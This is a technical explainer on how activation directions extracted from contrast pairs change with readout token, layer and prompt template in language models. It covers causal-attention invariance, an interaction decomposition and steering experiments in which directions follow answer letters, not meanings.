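# How readout position and layer change an activation direction when the prompt template is reordered or padded

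## Directions, templates, token positions and layers

A language model represents each piece of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Many concepts, such as truthfulness, sentiment and the refusal of a request, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. A *direction* in this sense is a vector that researchers take to stand for a concept. They use it to score texts by measuring how far a text's activation vector lies along it. They also add it to the activations while the model runs, which is called *steering* and tends to make the output show more of the concept.

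To find a direction for a concept, researchers compare activations from prompts that contain the concept with activations from prompts that lack it. They compare them at one layer of the network and usually at one token (a word, part of a word, punctuation mark or special marker). The prompts also contain text unrelated to the concept, such as instructions, answer options and chat-format markers. Rearranging that text may change the direction, even though the concept and the examples stay the same. How much it changes depends partly on which layer and token the researchers read.

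### From a contrast pair to a direction

A *contrast pair* is two prompts meant to differ only in one concept. If the concept is truth, one prompt could contain the statement "Paris is the capital of France." and the other "Rome is the capital of France." These prompts also differ in the city they name, so a direction from this pair alone would mix truth with Paris. In a second pair, "Rome is the capital of Italy." and "Paris is the capital of Italy.", the true statement names Rome. Averaging over both pairs cancels most of the city difference and keeps the difference in truth.

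The researcher places each statement in a *template*, the fixed text and special tokens around the content. The model then computes a vector for every token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this vector as initially encoding the token and its position in the text. Each layer then adds the output of an attention step, which uses the current token and the ones before it, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which uses only the current token. The running sum is the *residual stream*, the activation used in most of this work. Here, $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ denotes the residual stream of prompt $x$ after layer $\ell$ at token $t$. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, arrange the vectors of one layer as a matrix with a row for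 each token, so extraction means picking a layer and then a row. A 32-layer model with a 40-token prompt has 1,280 such vectors.

With $N$ contrast pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x_i^+$ with the concept and a prompt $x_i^-$ without it, the *mean difference* is

$$v_{\ell,t}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_{\ell,t}(x_i^+)-h_{\ell,t}(x_i^-)\right].$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the average difference between paired activations equals the average activation of one class minus that of the other, so the pairing does not affect the result. Pairing does help the researcher keep the two classes alike in everything except the property being contrasted.

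The mean difference is the best single steering vector by one measure. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, looked for the vector $v$ that, added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners, as measured by the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}\lVert h^+-h^--v\rVert^2$. The gradient with respect to $v$ is $-2\,(\mathbb{E}[h^+-h^-]-v)$, which is zero exactly when $v$ is the mean difference. However, this result is relative to the activations used. If a template makes true statements differ from false ones in some other way at the chosen token, the mean difference includes that too and is still optimal by this measure.

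A *probe* gets to a direction by another route. It is a classifier, here a linear one, that researchers train to predict the label $y$ (1 for true, 0 for false) from the activation:

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy $-\sum_i\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. The weight vector $w$ is also a direction, but it need not point the same way as the mean difference, because training tends to give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class, while the mean difference does not adjust for that variation.

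Either recipe yields one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), some researchers then pick the candidate that has the strongest or most interpretable effect on the output when added, while others use a statistic such as the similarity between candidates. So the layer and token behind a published direction often come from a search that the researchers ran under one particular template.

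### What "last token" refers to

Many papers report reading "the last token", but which token that is depends on the prompt format. Meta's documentation page *Llama 3.1* gives a raw format for the pretrained model, in which the text follows a start-of-input marker. A bare statement in this format ends with its own full stop. The chat format for the instruction-tuned model adds markers and a header naming the speaker's role to each message. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the assistant's header, and the assistant's reply comes next. Davarmanesh and colleagues list this header's four tokens: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker, and a line break.

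Here is the Paris statement in a chat template that also asks a question. Tokenisers split text differently, so the table treats each word and punctuation mark as one token.

| Part of the input, in order | Tokens | Readout positions in this part |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | start-of-text marker, user header, line break | none |
| Lead-in | Statement : | none |
| Content | Paris is the capital of France . | the full stop is the content-end token; all seven tokens form the span for a span mean |
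| Answer scaffold | Is this true ? ( A ) Yes ( B ) No . Answer with a letter . | none |
| End of the user's message | end-of-turn marker | none |
| Assistant header | opening marker, "assistant", closing marker, line break | the line break is the final token |
| Answer, if the researcher appends one | ( A | the letter A is the answer token |

A *readout position* is the token, or set of tokens, whose activation the researcher reads. The *content-end token* is the last token of the passage that carries the concept, before any closing template text. The *final token* is the last token of the whole input, usually a template token just before the model's reply. The *answer token* states the answer; it may be an option letter, as here, or the last token of a name. A researcher who appends an answer makes that letter the end of the input, and the line break is then no longer last. A *span mean*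 averages the activations over a stretch of tokens $S$:

$$\bar h_{\ell,S}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}h_{\ell,t}(x).$$

In the raw format, the full stop of a bare statement is both the content-end token and the final token. In the Llama chat format, the final token comes five tokens after the end of the user's message, even if the template contains no question. So "the last token" of "Paris is the capital of France." can be a full stop in one paper and a line break in another.

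The *answer scaffold* is the part of a template that lists the options, their labels and the instruction to answer. *Padding* is extra text or tokens in a template that do not bear on the concept. Real templates already contain some. For example, the system message in Meta's example opens with two lines of dates, which are irrelevant to whether Paris is the capital of France. In an unrelated technical sense, padding also means the blank tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length, for which Llama 3.1 has a special token. If these blanks are on the right, a script that takes the vector at index −1 reads a blank token for every prompt except the longest.

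### Where the common readouts come from

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the final token as a readout position. Zou and colleagues placed each text in a template that asks the model to consider the amount of a concept in the text and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of <concept> is". They read the activation at "is". A model trained on next-token prediction must predict the continuation from that position, so they expected information about the concept to be available there. Even in this raw prompt, the final token is part of the template, not the content. They also tried reading the token that names the concept, such as "happiness", and suggested averaging when the name spans several tokens, but they made the last token their default. To get a direction, they mostly applied principal component analysis, which finds the line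 along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences between paired activations.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), a steering method that uses the answer token as its readout position. The prompts are multiple-choice questions with two options. One question, used for corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction), tells the model that its developers would like it to speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. Option A accepts the change and option B refuses it. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in their last token, because one ends with "(A" and the other with "(B". The researchers read the residual stream at that letter, and the CAA vector is the mean difference over many such questions. Activation addition, an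 earlier method by Turner and colleagues, used one pair of prompts; Panickssery and colleagues expected hundreds of diverse pairs to give a less noisy vector.

Such a tight contrast has a drawback, because the activation at the letter also encodes which letter it is. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations into an A group and a B group, whatever the behaviour. If A marked the target behaviour in every question, the mean difference would include the full difference between A and B. Using A for the behaviour in half the questions and B in the other half cancels that difference. To choose the layer, they steered at each layer in turn and compared the effects on held-out questions, which led them to layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

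Averaging activations over the response suits concepts expressed throughout a reply, such as a persona. Zou and colleagues had earlier collected activations at every response token for what they called functions, such as honesty, but they kept each token's vector separate. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) average them. They had models play 275 roles and generated 1,200 responses for each, from five system prompts and 240 questions. They discarded responses that a judge model rated as not expressing the role sufficiently, then averaged the residual stream over all response tokens to get a vector for each role. Their axis is the mean vector for the default assistant minus the mean of the role vectors. They describe the extraction as similar to earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

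*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses the same kind of average to capture an effect across the whole generation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a study of models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data, first averages within each response and then over 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses, so every pair counts equally. Pooling all the tokens would give long responses more weight. The same paper cautions that its direction may also encode differences in content or style. Its contrast is looser than CAA's because the two responses can differ in nearly every word.

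### Reading in one place and using the direction in another

Once researchers have a direction $v$, they can score a new text by the dot product

$$s(x)=v^\top h_{\ell,t}(x),$$

or steer the model by replacing $h_{\ell,t}$ with $h_{\ell,t}+\alpha v$, where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. Nothing in either formula requires the token to be the one that supplied $v$, and in practice it usually isn't. CAA reads its vector at a letter that already stands in the text and adds it at every position after the user's prompt, including positions where the model has yet to choose a letter. Davarmanesh and colleagues extract from one token at each layer and add the result to all tokens. Lu and colleagues extract from an average over the response and steer at every token position.

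The layer can also differ between extraction and use. The CAA vector from layer 13 still steered the model when Panickssery and colleagues added it at other layers, until its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The template can differ as well. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors under seven types of prompt but tested all of them on prompts of one fixed format, so any difference between the vectors comes from the extraction. A researcher who changes the template for both extraction and use cannot tell whether the direction itself changed or the activations it is applied to.

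### Measuring dependence on a template

*Template dependence* is how much a direction, or its performance, changes when only the template changes. To compare the directions themselves, take $v_A$ from template A and $v_B$ from template B, with the same statements, layer and kind of readout position, and compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v_A,v_B)=\frac{v_A^\top v_B}{\lVert v_A\rVert\,\lVert v_B\rVert}.$$

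This is the *cross-template cosine*. It is 1 when the two directions point the same way, 0 when perpendicular and −1 when opposite, and it ignores their lengths. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 is far from chance even though it looks low.

A low cosine does not show that a direction fails under the other template. Suppose true and false statements differ clearly along two perpendicular axes. A direction along either axis separates them perfectly, yet the cosine between the two directions is 0. Hence the need for *cross-template transfer*, the performance of a direction from one template when researchers test it on another. A common yardstick is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives that a score catches against the share of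 negatives it wrongly flags as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+>s_j^-]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+=s_j^-]\right),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the positive and negative examples and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the direction ranks the classes the wrong way round more often than not.

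AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If a new template adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC doesn't change, but accuracy at the old threshold may fall sharply. A monitor with a fixed threshold would then fail even though the direction is as good as before. The mean difference is also unaffected by anything a template adds equally to both prompts of a pair, because the subtraction removes it, but it keeps any change the template makes to the difference between true and false statements at the token the researcher reads. This leaves the question of which readouts still give the same direction when the statements, model and layer stay the same and only the template changes.

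## What causal attention implies when a template changes

Most language models that write text are *decoder-only*. In these models, a *causal mask* in the attention step keeps each token from using later tokens. The vector at the last token of a statement is therefore the same whatever the template puts after the statement, and no experiment is needed to show this. Text before the readout position can change the vector, and subtracting one vector in a contrast pair from the other removes only part of that change.

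### Text after the readout position

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a transformer layer as two additions to the residual stream. With the causal mask made explicit, and without a normalisation step that works on each token separately, the update at token $t$ is

$$\hat h_{\ell,t}=h_{\ell-1,t}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}\big),\qquad h_{\ell,t}=\hat h_{\ell,t}+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(\hat h_{\ell,t}\big).$$

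Nothing after token $t$ enters this update, a restriction that Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also spell out in theirs. Before the first layer, the vector at token $t$ depends only on that token and its position. Now suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ the vectors at positions 1 to $t$ depend only on the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$. Then everything that enters the update at layer $\ell$ depends only on those tokens, and so does the result. Going up from the first layer, this gives for every layer

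$$h_{\ell,t}(x)=f_\ell(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

If two templates are identical up to and including the content-end token, each statement has the same vector at that token under both templates, at every layer. Any method that uses only those vectors, such as a mean difference or a probe trained with the same settings, therefore returns the same direction for both templates, and the cross-template cosine is exactly 1. In the chat template around "Paris is the capital of France.", swapping "Yes" and "No", deleting the question or changing the assistant header would not change the vector at the full stop. The span mean over the statement's seven tokens would also stay the same, because all seven come before the change.

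The tokens must stay the same, not just the characters, and some tokenisers merge a full stop with a following line break into one token. Changing the input length can also cause tiny rounding differences. Apart from these cases, if only later text has changed and the cosine at the content end is clearly below 1, the script is probably reading the wrong token.

Under causal attention, text after the readout position cannot affect the activation there, but text before it can. Attention gives every visible token some positive weight, so even an irrelevant instruction in front of the statement can shift the vectors that follow it. Moving the question from after the statement to before it can therefore change the activation at the content-end token.

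The causal mask that protects a token from changes in later text also keeps information from that text out of the token's vectors. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) measured how this affects multiple-choice reading comprehension. Across 21 decoder-only models and four datasets, accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. When the passage comes last, the vectors at the option tokens cannot contain information about which option it supports. The models scored about as well in this order as they did with no passage. They could still repeat the options correctly, so failure to recall the options does not explain the lower accuracy.

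Ok and Lee then blocked attention from the options to the passage in the passage-first order, which cut accuracy to 42.5%. In the passage-last order, repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Copying option vectors from the passage-first order into the passage-last order raised it by 6.0 points on average. But in the six Llama models the change ranged from −5.6 to +1.5 points, so the copying experiment gives little support to their explanation for that family.

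A stable direction can be useless. If the concept is "supported by the passage" and the passage comes after the readout token, the direction will be the same whatever text follows, so it will contain nothing about the concept. The Paris statement doesn't have this problem because its truth doesn't depend on what follows.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for bidirectional models, in which a token can attend to text on both sides. Ok and Lee found an accuracy gap between the two orders of only 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder is bidirectional, as expected if option vectors can take in a later passage. They found almost no gap in BERT and similar encoder-only models, but these scored between 21% and 24% on four-option questions, which is near chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. A better comparison is Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model with bidirectional attention inside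 blocks, which also showed almost no gap. FalconMamba-7B, which reads left to right but does not use attention, had a gap of 18.5 points. The invariance thus comes from left-to-right processing, and causal attention is one way to get it.

### What the subtraction removes

When the template changes before the readout position, it helps to split the activation into parts. Fix a layer and a readout position. Let $h(c,T)$ be the average activation of the statements in class $c$ (+ for true, − for false) under template $T$, and write

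$$h(c,T)=\mu+\alpha_c+\beta_T+\gamma_{c,T}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over both classes and all the templates in the comparison. The *concept term* $\alpha_c$ is the average for class $c$ over all templates, minus $\mu$. The *template term* $\beta_T$ is the average for template $T$ over both classes, minus $\mu$. The *interaction* $\gamma_{c,T}$ is the remainder, which is the part of the template's effect that differs between true and false statements. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, split last-token activations in the same way. They stress that the equation holds exactly, since each term is an average minus the terms already counted. It requires no assumptions about how the model works.

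If both members of every pair use template $T$, the mean difference is

$$v_T=h(+,T)-h(-,T)=(\alpha_+-\alpha_-)+(\gamma_{+,T}-\gamma_{-,T}).$$

The overall mean and the template term cancel, but the interaction remains. Under this design, only the interaction can make two templates give different directions.

If truth value and template do not interact, every template gives the same direction. Im and Li analysed an ideal case in which every pair differs by one constant vector, and the mean difference recovers that vector exactly. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) considers any embedding that depends on several factors and shows that linear analogies such as "king − man = queen − woman" hold exactly when the pairwise interactions vanish. The analogy needed here is that true minus false under template A equals true minus false under template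 B.

With just two templates, the interaction has a simple form. The terms have to average to zero over templates, so whatever A adds to the shared direction, B subtracts. Writing $a$ for the shared part and $g$ for the interaction part,

$$v_A=a+g,\qquad v_B=a-g.$$

If $a$ and $g$ are perpendicular, the cross-template cosine is

$$\cos(v_A,v_B)=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

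It drops to 0 when the interaction is the same length as the shared part, and becomes negative when the interaction is longer. Averaging the two directions leaves $a$.

The design is worse if only one member of each pair carries some extra text, for instance an instruction that appears in all the positive prompts and none of the negative ones. With the extra text as template A and its absence as template B, the mean difference becomes

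$$h(+,A)-h(-,B)=(\alpha_+-\alpha_-)+(\beta_A-\beta_B)+(\gamma_{+,A}-\gamma_{-,B}).$$

Now the template term stays as well, and adding more pairs does not remove it, because every pair has the same offset. (If A and B are the only templates in the average, the last bracket is zero, which leaves the concept plus the whole effect of the extra text.) The exception is again a readout before the extra text, where the vectors under A and B are identical.

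In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the same four-part split to words in different grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. In six pretrained transformers, the interaction was consistently present and grew across layers. They also trained small networks on artificial languages built with no interaction, and networks with a nonlinear activation function still developed one. It was small, with a median share of 0.0056 in the widest networks, but distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, where chance would give about 5%. A linear network cannot create an interaction in this way, because a linear function of a sum is the sum of the separate effects.

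We should expect some interaction wherever a nonlinear network combines the concept with the template. The interaction sizes that Houghton and colleagues measured don't apply here, because they studied a word and its grammatical class rather than a concept and a template, but their method for handling noise does. Because sampling error looks like interaction, they split their observations into two halves, estimated each component in both, and took the dot product of the two estimates, so that independent noise cancels on average. A researcher comparing templates can also avoid some of the sampling error by using the same statements in both.

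### An invented example with four tokens

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the activation space has two axes, one for the concept and one for the answer letter, and a prompt has four tokens, of which the third is the content-end token and the fourth is the final token. In the original template, A means "true" and B means "false". The table gives the average difference in activation between true and false prompts at each token, written as (concept, answer letter), before and after swapping the meanings of the letters.

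| Readout | Original letters | Letters swapped | Cross-template cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second token | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | undefined |
| Content-end token | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Final token | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.6 |
| Mean over all four tokens | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |

The option list comes after the third token, so the swap cannot affect the first three. The final token attends to both the statement and the options. Its vector encodes whether the statement is true and, in the second coordinate, which letter the model is about to output. For a true statement that letter is A under the original template and B after the swap, so the second coordinate changes sign. The cosine is $(1\cdot1+2\cdot(-2))/5=-0.6$. In the terms used above, $a=(1,0)$ and $g=(0,2)$.

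The span mean falls in between because it averages the final token with tokens that the template change does not affect. A mean over only the first three tokens would be (1/3, 0) under both templates, so the cosine would be 1.

Transfer fails at the final token too. Scoring the swapped prompts with the original direction gives $(1,2)\cdot(1,-2)=-3$, so a true statement scores 3 points lower than its false partner. If nothing else varied, the AUROC would be 0, even though the first coordinate still separates true from false as well as before. Averaging the two final-token directions gives (1, 0), which separates true from false under both templates. The letter components cancel completely only because they are equal and opposite. If the direction after the swap were (1, −1.5), the average would be (1, 0.25), which keeps some of the letter component.

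If we append four padding tokens to the original template and take the span mean over eight tokens, the differences at the original tokens cannot change, but the span mean can.

- If the differences at the padding tokens are all (0, 0), the span mean goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25). It is half as long and points the same way. Its cosine with the concept axis stays at 0.71. Steering with the same multiplier $\alpha$ would push the model half as hard.
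- If each padding token has a difference of (0, 1), the span mean becomes (0.25, 0.75). Its cosine with the concept axis falls from 0.71 to 0.32, because half the tokens in the average now contribute nothing but the answer letter.

If $n$ original tokens have mean difference $m$ and $k$ padding tokens have mean difference $p$, the new span mean is $(nm+kp)/(n+k)$. Padding dilutes the direction when $p$ is zero and rotates it when $p$ is nonzero and not parallel to $m$. The cross-template cosine can understate the damage. It is still 0.89 between the unpadded and rotated span means, because the unpadded mean already had a large letter component.

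A readout at index −1 would behave differently again, because it would now land on the last padding token. In the first case, there is no difference to read at that token.

### How depth enters

A template token starts out with no information about the statement. For example, the line break at the end of Llama's chat header is the same token in both prompts of a pair, so its content contributes no difference before the first layer. Information about the statement can reach it only through attention. Attention at a given layer reads the previous layer's output at earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an attention head therefore cannot use something that the model computes at an earlier token only in a later layer. A direction for truth can appear at the final token only after the model has processed the statement and moved the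 result to that token.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, examined which of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers perform this movement. Their prompts mention a name and then ask for it. They let the last position obtain the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers, but it did when the window was in the second half, mostly because of one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end.

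The tokens between the name and the end of the prompt needed to attend to the name in far fewer layers. When He and colleagues cut these tokens' attention to the name and then restored it in only two layers, such as 5 and 6, exact copying improved substantially. Most of these tokens did not store the name in a form that the model could copy, but they seemed to help the last position find it. A span mean may therefore include tokens after a statement that hold no copy of the concept but still carry some trace of it. Copying a name is simpler than judging whether a statement is true, so the layer numbers may not apply to other concepts.

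Late layers are more closely tied to the next output. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half at earlier tokens barely affected the computation at later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. But the late layers were as important as the early ones for the prediction at the current token. This fits the name-copying result, since attention at the last position can retrieve information in late layers that was computed at earlier tokens in early layers. It also suggests that the second half of the model mostly refines each token's own next-token prediction, which at the final token is the start of the reply.

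On multiple-choice tasks, the prediction depends on the answer format. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) translated the vectors at each layer into token predictions and found that the valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, and that the model chose between them later. They also took the vector at the answering position of a sentiment question, with the options "positive" and "negative", and copied it into a run on a knowledge question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer. By the late layer, then, the vector already specified an answer in its own template's vocabulary. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) similarly reports that, on factual questions with several correct answers,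 attention at the last token raises the scores of the possible answers from layer 28 onwards.

An answer letter is a problem for the mean difference because it belongs entirely to the interaction between class and template. In the example, a true statement goes with A in one template and B in the other, so the concept term contains no letter. Each template also has A as the answer for one class and B for the other, so the template term contains no letter either.

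Arora and colleagues followed an interaction of this kind through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In their prompts, two months set an interval, and the model must name the month that lies the same interval from a third, so the answer depends on all three months jointly. The joint effect of the first two months mattered most for accuracy at layers 15 to 17. Around layers 17 and 18, the three-way interaction grew sharply and began to line up with the answer. Removing it after that point greatly reduced accuracy, which shows that the model's answers depended on it. They also found that activation vectors grow longer with depth mostly because of the mean, which the subtraction removes, so a long activation at a late layer does not imply a strong concept signal.

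Together these results suggest that final-token directions should depend more on the answer format at later layers. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) accordingly found in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that steering effects tied to the answer letter emerged mainly at later layers and almost disappeared for directions read before the options.

In the invented example, the final token's difference might be (0, 0) in the first layers, (1, 0) in the middle layers and (1, 2) only in the last layers. Reading it at a middle layer would then give a cosine of 1 under the letter swap, the same as at the content end. In a real model, the final token may start to encode the letter before it fully encodes whether the statement is true, and then no layer at that token gives the concept alone.

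## Answer options relabelled and reordered

Gao and colleagues ran a real version of the letter swap in the invented example. They extracted steering directions under one assignment of meanings to letters, then changed the letters, the order of the options and the kind of identifier in the test prompts only. Because the directions stayed fixed, any difference in their effect comes from the template of the test prompt.

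The main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking food on a boat is labelled "expected" for a chef and "taboo" for an engineer. Each contrast pair keeps the setting and the behaviour and changes only a constraint such as the person's role. The template contains the scenario and a question about how to classify the behaviour. These are followed by the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected" with short descriptions, an instruction to answer with a letter, and finally "Answer:".

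Gao and colleagues read the activation at the final token of the prompt, the end of "Answer:", about three quarters of the way up the network. They took a mean difference for each of three contrasts: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with no chat markers in the prompts.

Unlike in the original CAA, neither prompt in a pair contains an answer. But in every taboo-to-expected pair, the correct letter is A for one prompt and C for the other, and the letters are not balanced, so the direction can encode the letter as well as the concept.

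### Meaning, index and row on one item

Take the taboo-to-expected direction. At extraction, "taboo" was option A in the first row and "expected" was option C in the third. A gain for C could therefore come from its meaning, its letter or its place in the list. The following test item, which Gao and colleagues use as their worked example, separates the three:

| Row | Identifier | Index | Meaning |
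|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | 3 | normal |
| 2 | X | 1 | expected |
| 3 | Y | 2 | taboo |

The index is the identifier's place in its own series, so A, X and 1 have index 1, and C, Z and 3 have index 3. $s(o)$ is the log-likelihood of identifier $o$ as the answer. The same direction now has three possible targets.

- *Semantic-label following* means that steering raises $s(X)-s(Y)$, because X now means "expected" and Y means "taboo".
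- *Extraction-index following* means that it raises $s(Z)-s(X)$, because Z and X have the indices that C and A had at extraction.
- *Extraction-row following* means that it raises $s(Y)-s(Z)$, because Y and Z stand in the rows where "expected" and "taboo" stood.

On this item, the three differences sum to zero, so steering cannot raise all of them at once. The meaning effect, the index effect and the row effect are the changes in these differences when the researchers add 0.8 times the direction at the final token.

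### Reassigning the letters

The first test keeps the identifiers A, B and C in their usual rows and changes only their meanings. The values are changes in log-likelihood, averaged over the four models and three contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A / B / C | Index effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
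| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter over the source letter by about 100. Under the original assignment, this gain could belong to either the letter or its meaning, because the two coincide. When the letters are reassigned to different meanings, most of the gain stays with the old letter. With A and C exchanged, the direction has no effect on average on the option whose meaning it is supposed to promote.

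The six assignments can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the original gain depended on the letter and how much on the meaning, though Gao and colleagues do not calculate this. Across the six, every ordered pair of letters serves as target and source exactly once, so a score change that depends only on the letter adds up to zero in the meaning column, and one that depends only on the meaning adds up to zero in the index column. The index column averages 3.6 and the meaning column 1.0. Their sum, 4.6, is almost exactly the effect under the original assignment, which suggests that treating the two parts as additive is reasonable here. By this estimate, nearly four fifths of the original gain depended on the letter (or its row, since the letters kept their rows in this test).

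The directions may look tied to letters because the models were not good at the task and never identified the meaning. Without steering, the models classified between 47% and 51% of the prompts correctly, where guessing would give 33%. To check this explanation, Gao and colleagues used the larger test described next and looked only at the 309 pairs that a model got right under all six assignments. The index effect still exceeded the meaning effect by 0.43, compared with 0.58 for the full set. Poor performance may therefore explain some of the letter-following, but not most of it.

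The result also held when Gao and colleagues used a form of inference-time intervention, which steers a few selected attention heads instead of the residual stream. The index effect was between 6.3 and 7.3 under every new assignment, while the meaning effect ranged from −3.1 to 1.7. These averages exclude Llama, where the method produced no gain even with the original letters.

### Other identifiers and row orders

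The larger test crosses the six assignments with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, giving 108 conditions per direction. Before counting a combination of model, assignment and identifiers, Gao and colleagues checked that the model understood the answer key by asking questions such as which identifier means "taboo". Sixty-two of the 72 combinations passed. The effects are again changes in log-likelihood, but without subtracting random vectors.

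| Model | Meaning effect | Index effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the index dominates and the row hardly matters. In Qwen, meaning has a larger effect than index or row, but the row effect is also substantial, so reordering the options would change what the direction does much more than in the other models.

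New identifiers weaken the index effect. In Mistral it drops from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, so much of what the direction promotes must be specific to the letters used at extraction. It is odd that any effect remains, because no extraction prompt listed Z as an option.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason. The study translated intermediate activations into token scores for multiple-choice prompts whose options had unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. Two models, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, sometimes favoured A, B, C or D first and switched to the listed letters only in late layers. If Gao and colleagues' models do something similar, steering towards C could become steering towards the third identifier on the list. This is speculative, as neither model was in the steering experiment. Gao and colleagues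 also caution that an index effect does not show that a model represents an abstract index.

### Reading before the options

A direction read at the content-end token, here the end of the scenario, cannot depend on the options that follow. Gao and colleagues extracted such directions at the same layer and added them at the final token, as before.

From here on, the effects are differences in probability between the target and source options, after scaling the probabilities of the three options to sum to 1. They are therefore not comparable with the log-likelihood values above. Each effect is an average over the five new letter assignments.

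| Where the direction comes from | Index effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | 0.218 | 0.017 |
| Content-end token | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Content-end token, rescaled to the length of the final-token direction | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The index effect falls by 98%, which the paper correctly presents as evidence that letter-following arises late in the prompt. This result is less informative than the meaning effect, because a direction that cannot encode the letter assignment would not be expected to favour the old letters. The meaning effect, reported only in the appendix, shows that the content-end direction barely works as a steering vector. It produces a gain of 0.007, which is less than one percentage point and smaller than the meaning effect of the letter-bound direction. Making the vector longer doesn't help.

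There are several possible reasons. The vector may be in the wrong place, because the model has to use something at the final token that it computed at the end of the scenario. Gao and colleagues tried adding the vector at the token it came from for four of the assignments, but they report only the index effect (about zero), so we don't know whether the meaning effect recovers. The layer may also be wrong. Gao and colleagues chose it for the final token, and the layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues suggest that vectors so late in the network mainly help predict the word right after their own token. At the end of a scenario, that word has little to do with social norms.

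The content-end activations may still contain the concept in a form that a probe could read. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier states may carry task information that this kind of steering does not express, but they did not score texts with these directions. They report that the directions from the two positions are nearly unrelated, with cosines between 0.03 and 0.18.

### Reading at a middle layer

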